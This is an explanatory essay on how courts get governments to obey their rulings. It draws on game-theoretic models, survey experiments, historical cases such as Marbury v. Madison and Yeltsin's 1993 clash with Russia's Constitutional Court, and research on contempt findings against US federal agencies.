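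A can't easily estimate that chance, because the two groups may disagree about what the ruler is allowed to do. Weingast thought a constitution could help by setting limits that both groups recognize, and other scholars have applied the argument to courts. A ruling is public, so A knows that B has heard it, and B knows that A has. This can work even if the judges are wrong, as long as each group expects the other to treat the ruling as the moment to act.

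Rulers can avoid this by mistreating one group at a time. Suppose the ruler takes 4 from A and leaves B alone. Whatever A does, B ends up with 10 if it stays out and 9 if it helps, so it has no immediate reason to help. B may still help if A will return the help later, but only if B helps now. B then gives up 1 now to end up with 9 instead of 6 if it is targeted next, which is worthwhile if B thinks the chance of that is more than one in three.

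Governor Faubus's white supporters were in B's position. Black families needed their help to punish his defiance, but the supporters had no reason to think he would target them next.

### Voters who learn from a ruling

Matthew Stephenson, a legal scholar at Harvard, developed the second idea in *Court of Public Opinion* (2004). In his account, voters want good policies but often can't judge a policy for themselves, and they suspect that the government's interests differ from their own. Judges have looked at the policy more closely, so voters who have some idea of the judges' leanings can learn from the ruling. They may then turn against a government that goes ahead with the policy anyway, even if they don't care about courts.

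How much voters learn depends on how differently the court treats good and bad policies. Suppose voters initially think there is a 30% chance that a policy is bad for them. The table applies Bayes' rule to three imaginary courts.

| Court | Strikes down bad policies | Strikes down good policies | Chance the policy is bad if struck down | Chance it is bad if upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
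| Hostile to the government | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Friendly to the government | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |

Voters become much more suspicious of the policy if the impartial court strikes it down. The hostile court strikes down nearly everything, so another ruling against the government barely changes their minds. The friendly court approves nearly everything, so voters learn little from its approval, but they should take notice on the rare occasions when it rules against its ally.

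Voters also learn little from a ruling if they already know what they think. Bavarians already knew whether they wanted crucifixes in classrooms, so this theory predicts that the German court's ruling would change few minds. The theory should work better for something like vaccine approval, which most people can't assess.

One weakness of the theory is that judges mostly decide whether a policy is legal, and an illegal policy can still be good for most voters. A ruling against such a policy gives voters a reason to punish the government only if the illegality is a sign of something else they care about, such as corruption or carelessness.

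### Experiments on defiance

Amanda Driscoll, Michael Nelson and Jay Krehbiel used survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary to test whether voters react at all in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (2025). Courts in the United States and Germany had a reputation for independence, while governments in Poland and Hungary had spent years bringing the courts under control. Poland's government, for example, had refused to publish rulings it disliked, according to Chilton and Versteeg.

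Nelson and Krehbiel's *Public Support for the Rule of Law* describes experiments in four countries, where the COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to use similar scenarios. In one experiment, nationally representative samples read about a constitutionally doubtful national lockdown and a challenge to it in the country's highest court. The researchers randomly varied whether the court approved the policy or struck it down. The executive went ahead in either case, and respondents then said what they thought of the policy. In other scenarios, the executive wanted to approve a vaccine before it had completed the legal process.

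Americans and Germans supported the lockdown less when the executive had bypassed the court than when the court had approved it. The difference depended on how strongly they supported the rule of law. In Poland and Hungary the court's decision made no difference, even among people who valued the rule of law most. So a government seems to lose support for bypassing a court only when citizens regard the court as independent and care whether the government obeys it.

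Nelson told Grossmann (2025), in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, that the effect "isn't enormous" and appears only among particular people.

The results only partly fit Stephenson's theory. If Polish and Hungarian respondents thought their courts were friendly to the government, like the third court in the table, they should have found a ruling against it especially informative. They may have found the scenario hard to believe, or assumed that any ruling from such a court reflected a political deal. But the simplest explanation is that people ignore courts they distrust, however those courts rule.

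Nelson says in Penn State's *Professor's new book examines public perceptions of independent courts* that judicial approval doesn't meaningfully increase support for controversial policies, although approval from a trusted court should also reassure voters if they learn from rulings in the way Stephenson suggests. Nelson's finding counts against Dahl's view that the Court mainly serves a governing coalition by making its policies legitimate. But Dahl had in mind acceptance that builds over years, which a survey about a hypothetical policy can't measure.

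The experiments are a much weaker test of Weingast's theory, because each respondent answers alone and has no reason to think about what other people will do. A ruling could bring people onto the streets without changing anyone's opinion of a policy, if each person now expects others to protest too. People could also disapprove of a policy but not protest, because each assumes that nobody else will.

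The researchers also told respondents plainly about the defiance. They therefore set the chance of being noticed in Vanberg's condition at 100% and measured part of the backlash. A real government can deny that it has disobeyed, as Bavaria did.

### When the president's own voters have to object

The main result held when the researchers randomly varied the party of the executive and of the person bringing the case. Driscoll told Grossmann that they were "heartened" by this, since so much research suggests that partisans forgive their own side almost anything.

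They became less sure after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and ran another American survey while correcting the proofs of the book. Ignoring a court did not lose Trump support among Democrats, because they were already upset about what he was doing. Any loss of support had to come from Republicans, and Nelson said not many of them got upset when Trump challenged the rule of law.

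When a court relies on voters to punish defiance, the lost votes may be too few to deter a president. Suppose a president's supporters make up 45% of the electorate, a third of them care strongly about the rule of law, and he loses a tenth of that third by defying a court. He loses 1.5% of the electorate. That could decide a close election, but it is a small loss compared with the benefit of a policy that he or his other supporters badly want. If he can't run again, the loss matters to him only if he cares about his party's future.

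Other experiments have found that partisanship matters more. These studied court-curbing (attempts to reduce a court's powers or independence) rather than disobedience to a ruling. In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson (2023) used scenarios and choices between hypothetical candidates, and found some evidence that Americans would punish politicians for attacking courts, though the size of the penalty varied. In another American experiment, they compared proposals to strip power from a court with similar proposals aimed at an executive agency. People were less willing to weaken the court than the agency, but this difference faded when their own party made the proposal.

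Court-curbing may be easier to excuse than defiance because it is often lawful. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) reports that Arizona and Georgia both added seats to their highest courts, which many people saw as an attempt to change the courts' ideological balance. A legislature that adds seats can say it followed the rules, which is harder for a governor who ignores a court order. The experiments' results may also differ because of their subject matter. Party loyalty perhaps predicted little about people's views of a hypothetical vaccine rule, but it predicts much more about their views of an attack on a court that has been ruling against their president.

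Democrats and Republicans may also have come to differ in their commitment to the rule of law since the book's main surveys. From 2020 onwards, the researchers asked more than 10,000 Americans about the rule of law and found support high and stable, apart from a rise just after the 2020 election. Nelson told Penn State that Democrats and Republicans had been equally committed until the previous summer, but that preliminary data suggested this might no longer be true.

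It also matters which court the president ignores. Most of the orders against the Trump administration came from district judges, who are less familiar to the public than the Supreme Court. By May 2026, district judges had found the administration in violation of orders in at least 31 lawsuits, according to an Associated Press count summarized by the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Driscoll expected people to care less about lower courts, but said early results suggested that people were "pretty responsive" to those courts too. In a September 2025 Marquette Law School poll, 64% of Americans said that a president had no more authority to ignore district court orders than Supreme Court rulings.

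### Support in principle and in practice

Americans overwhelmingly agree that presidents should obey courts, but they are less firm when a question includes a consequence. The table compares answers from several surveys. The first is from the September 2025 Marquette poll, reported in SSRS's *New Marquette Law School Poll national survey finds a continuing large majority* (2025). The second and third are figures O'Donohue uses in *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts* (2025) to argue that voters are a weak safeguard. The fourth is from Verasight's *A slim majority of Americans would not vote for officials defying the Supreme Court* (2026).

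| Question for US adults | Answer |
|---|---|
| Must a president obey a Supreme Court ruling? | 84% say yes |
| Should the president obey federal court rulings even if he disagrees with them? | 82% say yes |
| Should Trump keep deporting people despite a court order to stop? | 40% say yes, including 76% of Republicans |
| Would you vote to re-elect an official who had refused to follow a Supreme Court decision? | 55% say this is unlikely |

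The answers to the deportation question are the most worrying for a court. Most Americans did not say that Trump should carry on, but most of the voters whose disapproval would hurt him politically did. Simple reminders about the Constitution may not help much. In an experiment for *Americans Agree*, the advocacy group States United told some respondents that checks and balances exist to stop any branch from becoming too powerful. Those respondents were no more likely than the others to say that Trump should respect court rulings.

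O'Donohue, a political scientist, thinks leaders exploit this gap by what he calls court-baiting. They adopt a policy that is popular but probably illegal, wait for judges to block it, and then attack the judges for obstructing the people. He says Mexico's president Andrés Manuel López Obrador did this when the Supreme Court blocked his plan to put the National Guard under military control. If O'Donohue is right, a ruling can reduce the court's own support, because voters see the judges blocking something they want.

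A court can also have the public's loyalty without much approval for its current work. Marquette Law School (2026) found that 47% of Americans approved of the US Supreme Court's work in August 2026, down from 54% in March 2025 but up from 42% in April 2026. Approval was 74% among Republicans, 35% among independents and 22% among Democrats. Job approval is closer to specific support than to diffuse support. Far more people say that a president must obey the Court than say they approve of its work.

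Approval is therefore a poor measure of how well protected the Court is, and perceived independence may be a better one. In May 2026, Marquette Law School found that 52% of Americans thought politics mainly motivated the justices' decisions, while 48% thought the law did. The share choosing the law was 64% among Republicans and 33% among Democrats. Most Democrats (80%) and independents (60%) thought the Court was avoiding rulings against Trump.

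These divisions may help the Court when Trump is tempted to defy a ruling. Republican voters could punish him politically for defiance, and they are also the most likely to think that the justices follow the law. Since Republican presidents appointed most of the justices, a ruling against Trump would be hard to dismiss as partisan hostility, and Stephenson's theory predicts that it would be unusually persuasive. But Republican approval of the Court had fallen from its February 2025 level of 84%, and might fall further if the Court ruled against Trump on something his supporters cared about.

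### Disapproval and lost votes

Even the Verasight question, which asks directly about voting, is weak evidence of how many votes an official would lose, because it named no party or opponent. Some of the 55% would never have voted for a particular official anyway, so that official would lose no votes from them. Others might dislike the defiance but dislike the opponent more. Another 25% were neutral and 11% weren't sure, so a campaign would have many people to persuade.

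Experiments in which people choose between candidates are better, because respondents have to give something up. Engst and Gschwend similarly asked people in nine European countries to choose between hypothetical judicial reforms. They found consistent support for an independent judiciary, but warned that polarization and falling trust in courts strain this commitment. In a real election, though, voters also have to remember what happened, perhaps years earlier, and weigh it against prices, crime and other campaign issues.

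El Salvador shows why it is risky to rely on what people say in advance. In 2018, 83% of Salvadorans said that a president would not be justified in dissolving the highest court even in very difficult times. In 2021, President Nayib Bukele's side removed all the judges of the Constitutional Court, and over 70% of citizens supported it, according to O'Donohue. The surveys asked about slightly different things, since replacing a court's judges isn't quite the same as abolishing it, but that can hardly explain such a large reversal. By 2021, people were judging a president they liked rather than a hypothetical one.

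This evidence doesn't rule out that voters sometimes punish defiance. Politicians may also comply because they fear a backlash, even if none would come. But a government that defies a court and suffers no backlash will be less afraid the next time.

### Unions, parties and churches

If voters are unreliable, organized groups may do better. Chilton and Versteeg compared how well governments around the world respect the rights in their constitutions. Countries with independent courts tend to respect rights more in general. But Chilton and Versteeg found no sign that governments keep their constitutional promises better where independent judges have the power of judicial review, as they should if courts were enforcing the constitution.

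They did find better practice where constitutions protected the right to unionize, the right to form political parties, or freedom of religion. People exercise these rights through organizations that can defend them. Free speech and the ban on torture also matter to many people, but no comparable organization defends them by default.

Weingast's game suggests why this would matter. A worker deciding whether to strike has to guess how many others will join. A union already has members, leaders and money, so when it calls a strike, each worker has much better reason to expect others to join. It can also act for a member whom the government has singled out, which addresses the problem of group B staying out when the ruler targets only group A.

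Chilton and Versteeg's case studies in Tunisia, Myanmar and Russia support this explanation. Russian religious groups, for example, went to court but also lobbied sympathetic lawmakers, circulated petitions and ran education campaigns. The statistics alone are less convincing, because strong unions may make a country more likely both to put union rights in its constitution and to respect them, in which case the constitutional text might add little.

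They also suggest several possible explanations for their finding about courts. Courts that obstruct governments too often may get punished, judges may avoid major clashes or stay close to what majorities want, and courts may be badly equipped to prevent abuses such as torture. If judges mostly avoid clashes, the data contain little evidence of what happens when they don't.

Landau (2017), in *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review*, offers another way to read it. He describes two lines of scholarship. In one, outside support makes a court unnecessary, because political actors already protect the principle at stake. In the other, which includes Rosenberg's work, a court needs outside support to be effective. Landau thinks both are true in different situations. A ruling is futile if nobody will back it and redundant if powerful groups would have won without it. Courts could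 then matter a good deal in the cases in between and still add little on average across the world. He also thinks judges can help create the support they need, for instance by defining who benefits from a ruling so that more people have a reason to defend it.

O'Donohue's best example of organized resistance is Israel in 2023, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government announced a plan for sweeping limits on the judiciary. Trade unions, law firms, and technology and business leaders joined a long campaign against the plan, and military reservists threatened not to serve. Netanyahu didn't change his mind, but his defence minister publicly called for suspending the plan. O'Donohue argues that the protests also gave the Supreme Court more legitimacy to strike down one of the government's laws on the judiciary.

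We can't tell from one successful campaign how often such campaigns work, and Israel's protesters had unusual leverage. But they didn't have to wait for an election to use it, as voters mostly do, because a reservist who refuses to report for duty creates a problem for the government that week.

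## How judges adapt their rulings to the risk of defiance

Judges who expect a government to disobey a ruling can turn the case away, put off the decision, word the order loosely or decide for the government. Each of these makes it less likely that the government will openly defy the court, but the person who brought the case may get less than they are legally entitled to.

### What Marshall avoided in Marbury

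In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice Marshall struck down a federal law without giving the president any order to disobey.

In the election of 1800 the Federalists lost the presidency and Congress to Thomas Jefferson's Democratic-Republicans. In their last weeks in power they created new judgeships, and President John Adams filled them with allies. He also appointed his secretary of state, Marshall, as chief justice. When Jefferson took office, several appointees had not yet received their commissions, the documents confirming their appointments. Jefferson found the documents at the State Department and forbade anyone to deliver them. One was for William Marbury, a new justice of the peace in Washington. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order Jefferson's secretary of state, James Madison, to deliver it.

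Jefferson's party was already fighting the courts. In 1802 Congress passed the Repeal Act, which abolished the Federalists' new circuit courts. It then changed the Supreme Court's calendar so that the justices could not meet for fourteen months, because Jefferson worried that they would strike down the repeal. Days before the justices heard Marbury's case, Jefferson asked Congress to remove a Federalist judge, John Pickering.

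Marshall held that Marbury had a right to his commission and that the administration was breaking the law by withholding it, but that the Court could not help him. Marbury had gone straight to the Supreme Court under a provision of the Judiciary Act of 1789, which Marshall ruled void because it gave the Court more power than the Constitution allowed. The Court thus claimed the power to strike down federal laws without ordering Jefferson or Madison to do anything. In 1822 Jefferson was still complaining that Marshall had lectured him about a case the Court had no jurisdiction to decide.

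In *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy*, the political scientists Knight and Epstein model the conflict between Marshall and Jefferson as a game to explain why each acted as he did. Marshall decides *Marbury* and then *Stuart v. Laird*, the challenge to the Repeal Act. Jefferson can accept the rulings, refuse to deliver a commission, or try to have Marshall impeached and removed. Neither man knows whether Congress would support an impeachment.

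Knight and Epstein assume that Marshall cared most about establishing judicial review, then about getting rid of the Repeal Act, and least about Marbury's job and the impeachment fight. They weight these 3, 2, 1 and 1. After *Marbury*, his possible results in *Stuart* are:

| What happens | Judicial review | Repeal Act | Marbury's job | Impeachment | Marshall's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He upholds the Repeal Act and Jefferson leaves him alone | +3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
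| He strikes it down and Congress removes him | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| He strikes it down and the impeachment fails | +3 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 5 |

If Marshall puts the chance of removal at 80%, striking down the Repeal Act is worth 0.8 × (−7) + 0.2 × 5 = −4.6 to him, so he does better by upholding it. With these payoffs, he should strike it down only if he puts the chance below about 42%. The real Court upheld the act six days after *Marbury*, and Knight and Epstein conclude that this decision, not *Marbury*, saved Marshall from impeachment.

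Jefferson could still have tried to impeach Marshall after winning both cases. In the game, he does so if he opposes judicial review, because removing Marshall would also destroy it. If he favours judicial review, he scores 6 by leaving Marshall alone and 5 by impeaching him. Jefferson did leave Marshall alone, so Knight and Epstein infer that he favoured judicial review and that Marshall knew it.

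That is a lot to infer from weights they chose themselves. Jefferson may have been less sure of Congress than they assume, and the Senate did acquit another Federalist justice, Samuel Chase, in 1805. Marshall's fear is better documented. During the campaign against Chase, he suggested letting Congress reverse legal opinions it thought unsound instead of removing the judges who wrote them.

The game also can't explain why Marshall avoided giving Jefferson an order, because its payoffs include no penalty for open defiance, which a court without purse or sword has most reason to fear. If Marshall upholds the Repeal Act, his payoff is 0 whether he denies Marbury the commission or orders Madison to deliver it and Jefferson refuses.

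### When a ruling is worth the risk

Suppose that a ruling against the government is worth 4 to the judges if the government obeys. Open defiance costs them 8, because it shows other officials that they can ignore the court too. Upholding the government's action is worth 0. If *c* is the chance of compliance, the judges should rule against the government when

**4*c* − 8(1 − *c*) > 0, or *c* > 2/3.**

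At a 50% chance of compliance, the judges expect to lose 2 by ruling. At 80% they expect to gain 1.6. If Marshall had thought there was a 10% chance that Jefferson would deliver the commission, he would have expected to lose 6.8 by ordering it.

The threshold depends on how much the judges mind letting an unlawful act stand. If they count that as a loss of 2, they should rule whenever compliance is more likely than not. A judge who is horrified by an unlawful detention may therefore reasonably take a risk that she would avoid in a dispute about tariffs.

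### Tolerance intervals and Russia in 1993

A court can often choose whether to rule against a government and how far to go. Epstein and Knight, with Olga Shvetsova, described the limits on this choice as tolerance intervals. Epstein and Knight's *Efficacious judging on apex courts* defines a tolerance interval as the range around a political actor's ideal policy within which the actor will not challenge a ruling.

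Suppose a president's power over regional governments can be measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The president wants 80 and will accept anything from 60 to 100. Parliament wants 50 and will accept 30 to 70. Judges who think the constitution requires 40 can rule for 60 without provoking either. If they rule for 40, parliament will accept it but the president may retaliate. That ruling is more dangerous where the president can attack the court alone than where he needs parliament's help. Public support for the court widens both ranges by making an attack more politically damaging to the attacker.

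In 1993 Russia's Constitutional Court issued a ruling that the president would not tolerate. That September President Boris Yeltsin, who was deadlocked with parliament, issued a decree dissolving it. The court ruled that the decree was unconstitutional and was grounds for removing him from office. In early October troops loyal to Yeltsin shelled the parliament building, and a few days later he suspended the court. The judges did not resume work for more than a year, by which time Russia had a new constitution.

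The judges were more careful after that. Epstein and Knight report that the court devoted much less of its docket to federalism and the separation of powers, which had got it into trouble, and more to cases that could make it popular. In December 1995, during an election campaign, members of parliament asked the court to review the rule that a party list needed 5% of the vote to win seats. The court refused, and one of its judges, Boris Ebzeev, later said that it "should not be itching for a political fight".

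It is hard to tell where a tolerance interval ends until someone retaliates. If retaliation is the only evidence that a ruling fell outside the interval, no case could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would need to estimate the interval before the court rules, for example from a president's public threats and his control of the army. The theory also doesn't explain why the Russian judges took the risk. They may have misjudged Yeltsin's strength, or thought that keeping quiet while he dissolved parliament would be worse than losing.

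A government may also tolerate a ruling it hates because it finds the court useful in other cases. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, points out that most weapons against a court are blunt. Impeaching judges, adding seats or cutting budgets weakens the whole institution and can't simply reverse one decision. So a legislature should weigh everything it expects from the court. It should attack only when

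**harm from rulings it dislikes > value of rulings it likes + political cost of attacking.**

If the two terms on the right are worth 5 and 3, the court can do up to 8 units of harm before the legislature would gain by attacking it. This helps explain how the US Supreme Court can issue individual rulings that enrage Congress without being attacked. Yeltsin, by contrast, was fighting to stay in power, so the court's future usefulness probably mattered little to him.

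### Turning cases away and waiting

Courts can avoid many dangerous disputes by refusing to hear them. The US Supreme Court accepts fewer than 1% of the petitions it receives, and the German Constitutional Court takes up about 1% of constitutional complaints. Most of the rejected cases are probably weak or unimportant, so a court can easily turn away a dangerous one without attracting attention. The US justices used this power to stay out of the dispute over whether the Vietnam War was constitutional.

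American judges can also declare an issue a "political question", which the Constitution or common sense leaves to elected politicians. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, distrusted this doctrine. He accepted that some disputes are better settled outside the courts but thought a court should not give up its role merely because it fears tension with the other branches.

Epstein and Knight see one advantage in refusing to decide a case rather than ruling for the government, because the court avoids endorsing the policy. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. If the justices had refused to decide, the government could have gone ahead, but without a precedent that the Constitution allowed it. Their refusal would not have helped Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave his home.

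Judges who intend to rule can wait until politicians are calmer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the highest courts in the United States, Britain and Germany issued no major rulings on their governments' responses until 2004 or 2005, and Australia's waited until 2007. Courts can also rule at once but postpone the effect. When courts in South Africa and Canada recognised a right to same-sex marriage, they gave legislatures between one and two years to respond. These delays weren't necessarily a sign of fear, since legislatures need time to rewrite marriage laws, but they made couples wait for a right the courts had already recognised.

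### Vague rulings

A court can also rule against a government without saying exactly what it must do. Earlier research had found that officials are less likely to carry out vague rulings than clear ones, but Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, give two reasons why judges might still write them. Judges may be unsure which policy would achieve what they want, and so leave the details to officials who know more, as legislators do when they delegate to an agency. Judges may also expect defiance and want to hide it, since a vague ruling makes it hard to show that officials failed to comply.

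But a vague ruling also puts less pressure on officials to comply, because voters are much less likely to notice evasion when the order is unclear. *Backlash and discretion* describes how policymakers can interpret a vague opinion to suit themselves and ignore its spirit.

Suppose the earlier example also includes a vague ruling, which lowers the chance of compliance by 20 percentage points but cuts the harm of disobedience from 8 to 1 because few people can recognise that the ruling has been disobeyed. These numbers are invented and do not come from Staton and Vanberg's model.

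| Chance that officials obey a clear ruling | Value of a clear ruling | Value of a vague ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, the judges should uphold the government's action if the chance is below 40%, write a vague ruling if it is between 40% and about 86%, and write a clear one if it is higher. So the two-thirds rule holds only if a clear ruling is the judges' only alternative to upholding the action.

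Staton and Vanberg use *Brown II*, which called for school desegregation "with all deliberate speed", as an example of strategic vagueness. The wording probably helped the Court avoid some open defiance in Mississippi but delayed desegregation in the border states.

Researchers have tried to measure vagueness in large numbers of opinions. Ryan Black and colleagues used software that counts types of words, and found that US justices write more or less clearly depending on the risk that federal agencies or states will not comply. Epstein and Knight like this line of research but doubt that the software works reliably on legal texts, because it was built for ordinary language.

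In *No Public, No Power?*, Sternberg (2019) developed new measures for German and French constitutional rulings, partly by training software to recognise vague sentences. He concludes that courts adapt their language to the risk of noncompliance in ways that depend on their public support. That makes sense, because a clear order puts pressure on a government only if voters are likely to side with the court. But complicated subjects could produce both vaguer opinions and more disobedience, even if judges never thought about the risk.

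### Evidence that courts hold back

In a 2008 study, Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla examined whether judges at the European Court of Justice, which interprets European Union law, rule cautiously. Member governments can submit written arguments, called observations, in any case before the court, and these show the judges how many governments are on each side. According to Epstein and Knight's summary, the more observations supported one side, the more likely that side was to win. Carrubba and his colleagues attribute this to the risk that governments could join together to override a ruling that went against most of them.

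However, observations are also legal arguments, and a position that persuades many governments may persuade judges for the same reasons. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the data and argued that the threat of an override was not credible. Changing the EU's treaties requires every member state to agree, so a single government that likes a ruling can block an override. The threat is more serious when the court has interpreted ordinary EU legislation, which governments can usually amend with fewer votes.

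Bills to curb the US Supreme Court almost never pass, but Tom Clark, who studied them, argued that justices treat them as a sign that the Court is losing public support, and that they strike down fewer federal laws after Congress has introduced more of them. A study like this has to rule out the possibility that an unusually active period on the Court provokes the bills, in which case the next few years would probably be quieter even if the justices ignored them.

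Research on Argentina, which Epstein and Knight also describe, found that the country's Supreme Court tends to side with a united government and often defies a divided one. This pattern is harder to explain by the quality of the government's legal arguments, which shouldn't depend on its unity. But a united government may also find it easier to appoint friendly judges, as Dahl would have expected.

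Judges may also often be less cautious than these studies suggest. Jeffrey Segal, whom Whittington quotes, argued that models built around the interpretation of statutes underestimate the US Supreme Court's freedom in constitutional cases, because Congress can't overturn a constitutional ruling by passing a clearer law. Whittington thinks the justices need to adjust a constitutional ruling mainly when they fear for the Court's independence. The Court's retreat in 1937, during the New Deal conflict, fits that description, but such moments are rare.

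Judges also misjudge the risk. Yeltsin suspended a court that had ruled against him, and Hungary's legislature refused to reappoint many of the constitutional court's first judges after a series of bold decisions. Epstein and Knight conclude that judges often lack good information about politicians, or decide that a ruling is worth the punishment.

### Laws that legislators drop or soften

Legislators make the same kind of calculation about judges, as Hamilton predicted. In the *Marbury* game, Jefferson has the Repeal Act passed only if he thinks an impeachment has a better than even chance of succeeding. If he is less confident, he leaves the Federalists' new courts in place, because Marshall might strike down the repeal and survive. The Court then protects the Federalist judges without deciding a case about them.

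The real Congress showed less restraint, passing the Repeal Act and then stopping the Court from meeting. James Monroe warned his ally Jefferson that changing the Court's calendar would suggest that they distrusted what they had done. A legislature that fears a ruling may soften its law, but it may also try to weaken the judges before they rule.

Judicial review can even make legislators bolder. The political scientist James Rogers argued that judges see how a law works in practice, while legislators can only guess when they vote. Whittington concludes from this that legislators can pass riskier laws if they trust a friendly court to remove the ones that turn out badly. For this to work, they have to accept that the court will sometimes strike down a law they still want.

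These arguments don't establish whether restraint or boldness is more common. A bill that a minister abandons in a private meeting rarely leaves a public record, and a minister who mentions the court may be using it as an excuse to drop something unpopular. The German lawmakers who described trying to anticipate the court's decisions also admitted taking risks, so both effects can occur in the same parliament.

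### What a compliance rate measures

Judges may avoid rulings that would be defied, and legislators may avoid policies that would be struck down, so a court's compliance rate can be very misleading. For example, suppose the governments of three countries are each considering 100 unlawful policies. In the first two countries, the government would obey a ruling against 60 of them 95% of the time, and a ruling against the other 40 only 40% of the time. The first country's judges follow the two-thirds rule and let those 40 stand, while the second country's judges strike down all 100. In the third country, the government fears the court so much that it drops 80 of the policies, and it obeys 95% of the rulings against the other 20.

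| Court | Policies adopted | Rulings against the government | Rulings obeyed | Compliance rate | Unlawful policies that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 43 |
| Bold | 100 | 100 | 73 | 73% | 27 |
| Feared | 20 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 1 |

The cautious court and the feared court have the same compliance rate, although the cautious court leaves 43 unlawful policies in force and the feared court leaves only one. The bold court has the lowest compliance rate but stops more unlawful policies than the cautious court. The example leaves out any damage that 27 acts of defiance would do to the bold court's later rulings. Vague orders would raise the compliance rate further, since officials can satisfy them by doing very little.

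To tell these courts apart, a researcher would need to know what the judges declined to hear, which doubtful policies they upheld and how much they demanded in their orders. Trial courts offer somewhat better evidence than supreme courts, because their judges have to decide most of the cases properly brought to them. But trial judges can word an order cautiously, and people are less likely to pay for a lawsuit if they expect the government to ignore the result.

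## What a court can do when it is openly disobeyed

When the government ignores a US federal judge's order, the judge can question officials under oath, fine them and, in principle, jail them. A higher court can stop any of these steps, and some of them need help from people who work for the president.

### The steps open to a judge

When the winning party complains that nothing has changed, the judge can hold a hearing, demand documents and order officials to explain who decided what. She can also issue a more specific order, with fixed deadlines or regular progress reports, so that officials can no longer claim to have misunderstood it. If they disobey that order too, she can find them in contempt.

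Civil contempt pressures someone to comply through fines that grow each day or a jail term that ends as soon as the person obeys. A judge can also use it to make the disobedient party compensate the other side. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed fine or jail term, so obeying later doesn't end the punishment.

| Step | Whose cooperation it needs | How the government can resist |
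|---|---|---|
| Hearing and testimony | Officials and government lawyers | Claim that the information is privileged, or appeal before anyone testifies |
| Fine on an agency | Whoever controls the agency's budget | Claim sovereign immunity, the rule that the government pays only if it has consented |
| Fine on an official | The official | Reimburse the official with public money |
| Jail | The US Marshals Service | Tell the marshals not to act |
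| Criminal contempt | A prosecutor | Decline to prosecute, or pardon the person convicted |
| Penalties on government lawyers | Other judges and the bodies that license lawyers | Send different lawyers |

Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, notes that a statute requires the marshals to carry out every federal court order, and that they do so routinely. They still look like the weakest point, because they belong to the Justice Department and the president can dismiss their leaders. In the cases Parrillo found since the Civil War, nothing suggested that a president might call them off. Parrillo thought a president would do this only for an official or a policy of extreme importance to him, but a court is most likely to need the marshals in those same disputes.

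Criminal contempt depends on the executive both to prosecute and to let a conviction stand. Under the federal rules, a judge who wants someone prosecuted normally has to ask the Justice Department first, and can appoint another lawyer if it declines. The president can then pardon anyone the court convicts, which he can't do for civil contempt. In 2017 Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff, after a judge had convicted him of disobeying a federal court order on immigration arrests but before she had sentenced him.

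### Few penalties, but a finding that officials fear

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied what happens when a federal agency loses a case and still doesn't comply. Published appeal opinions contain little about this, so his team also searched trial court opinions, docket sheets and paper archives. They found more than 1,400 lawsuits since about 1990, or about one a week, in which someone had started contempt proceedings against a federal agency or official. Judges rarely made a contempt finding. Parrillo's sources contained 82 cases in which one did, mostly since 1945.

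| What the judge attached to the finding | Cases | Left after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on an agency | 13 | 3 |
| Jail for an official, or a credible threat of it | 4 | 3 |
| Fine on an official | 9 | 4 |
| Fine on a government lawyer | 7 | 5 |
| A ruling against the agency on the matter in dispute | 4 | 4 |
| Disciplinary proceedings against a lawyer | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing, or only a narrow award of legal fees | 43 | 36 |

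More than half of the penalties survived (21 of 39), but that count overstates how tough judges were. The three surviving fines on agencies were tiny, and nobody had appealed them. No official spent more than a few hours in jail. Only three fines on officials punished an agency's real disobedience, and they came to between $2,000 and $6,500 in 2017 dollars.

Judges did better with penalties that needed little from the executive. They made 11 of 13 stick when they disciplined lawyers or decided the disputed matter against the agency, compared with 10 of 26 when they tried to use fines or jail against agencies and officials. These numbers are small. Also, a judge can decide a matter against an agency only if she knows what the right result is, and she can't, for example, write a pollution standard herself.

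When courts were stopped from punishing the government for disobedience, it was usually a higher court that stopped them. In 1951 the federal appeals court in Washington came within two days of jailing the secretary of commerce, who had used aggressive tactics to avoid complying with a judgment. The Supreme Court suspended the penalty, and the winning side later settled for much less than it had won. Justice Robert Jackson accused his colleagues of signalling that they were unwilling to punish a government that broke the law.

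Courts treat other defendants much more harshly. One judge threatened IBM with fines of $150,000 a day, and the company apparently complied after its appeals failed. Pennsylvania's welfare department paid over $1.2 million in fines and never got the money back.

Parrillo gives several reasons for the leniency towards federal agencies. Judges often can't tell who in a large agency is to blame, and jailing its head would disrupt work unrelated to the case. A fine can also use up the money the agency needs to comply. But higher courts have carefully avoided ruling that penalties are unavailable, perhaps because even a remote chance of jail makes officials more careful.

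Officials mostly fear the finding of contempt itself. In 1984 a judge held William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, in contempt for failing to set an emission standard by a deadline. The judge imposed no penalty and gave the agency 30 more days. The Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation, said soon afterwards that the agency's managers took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real". Another official told the political scientist Robert Hume that her agency would "back off" if it thought a contempt citation was possible.

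Parrillo attributes this to shame. Senior officials live among lawyers, civil servants, journalists and members of Congress who expect the government to obey courts, and a contempt finding marks an official as having disobeyed one. The Justice Department's lawyers, who represent most agencies, also have to keep their credibility with judges they will appear before again.

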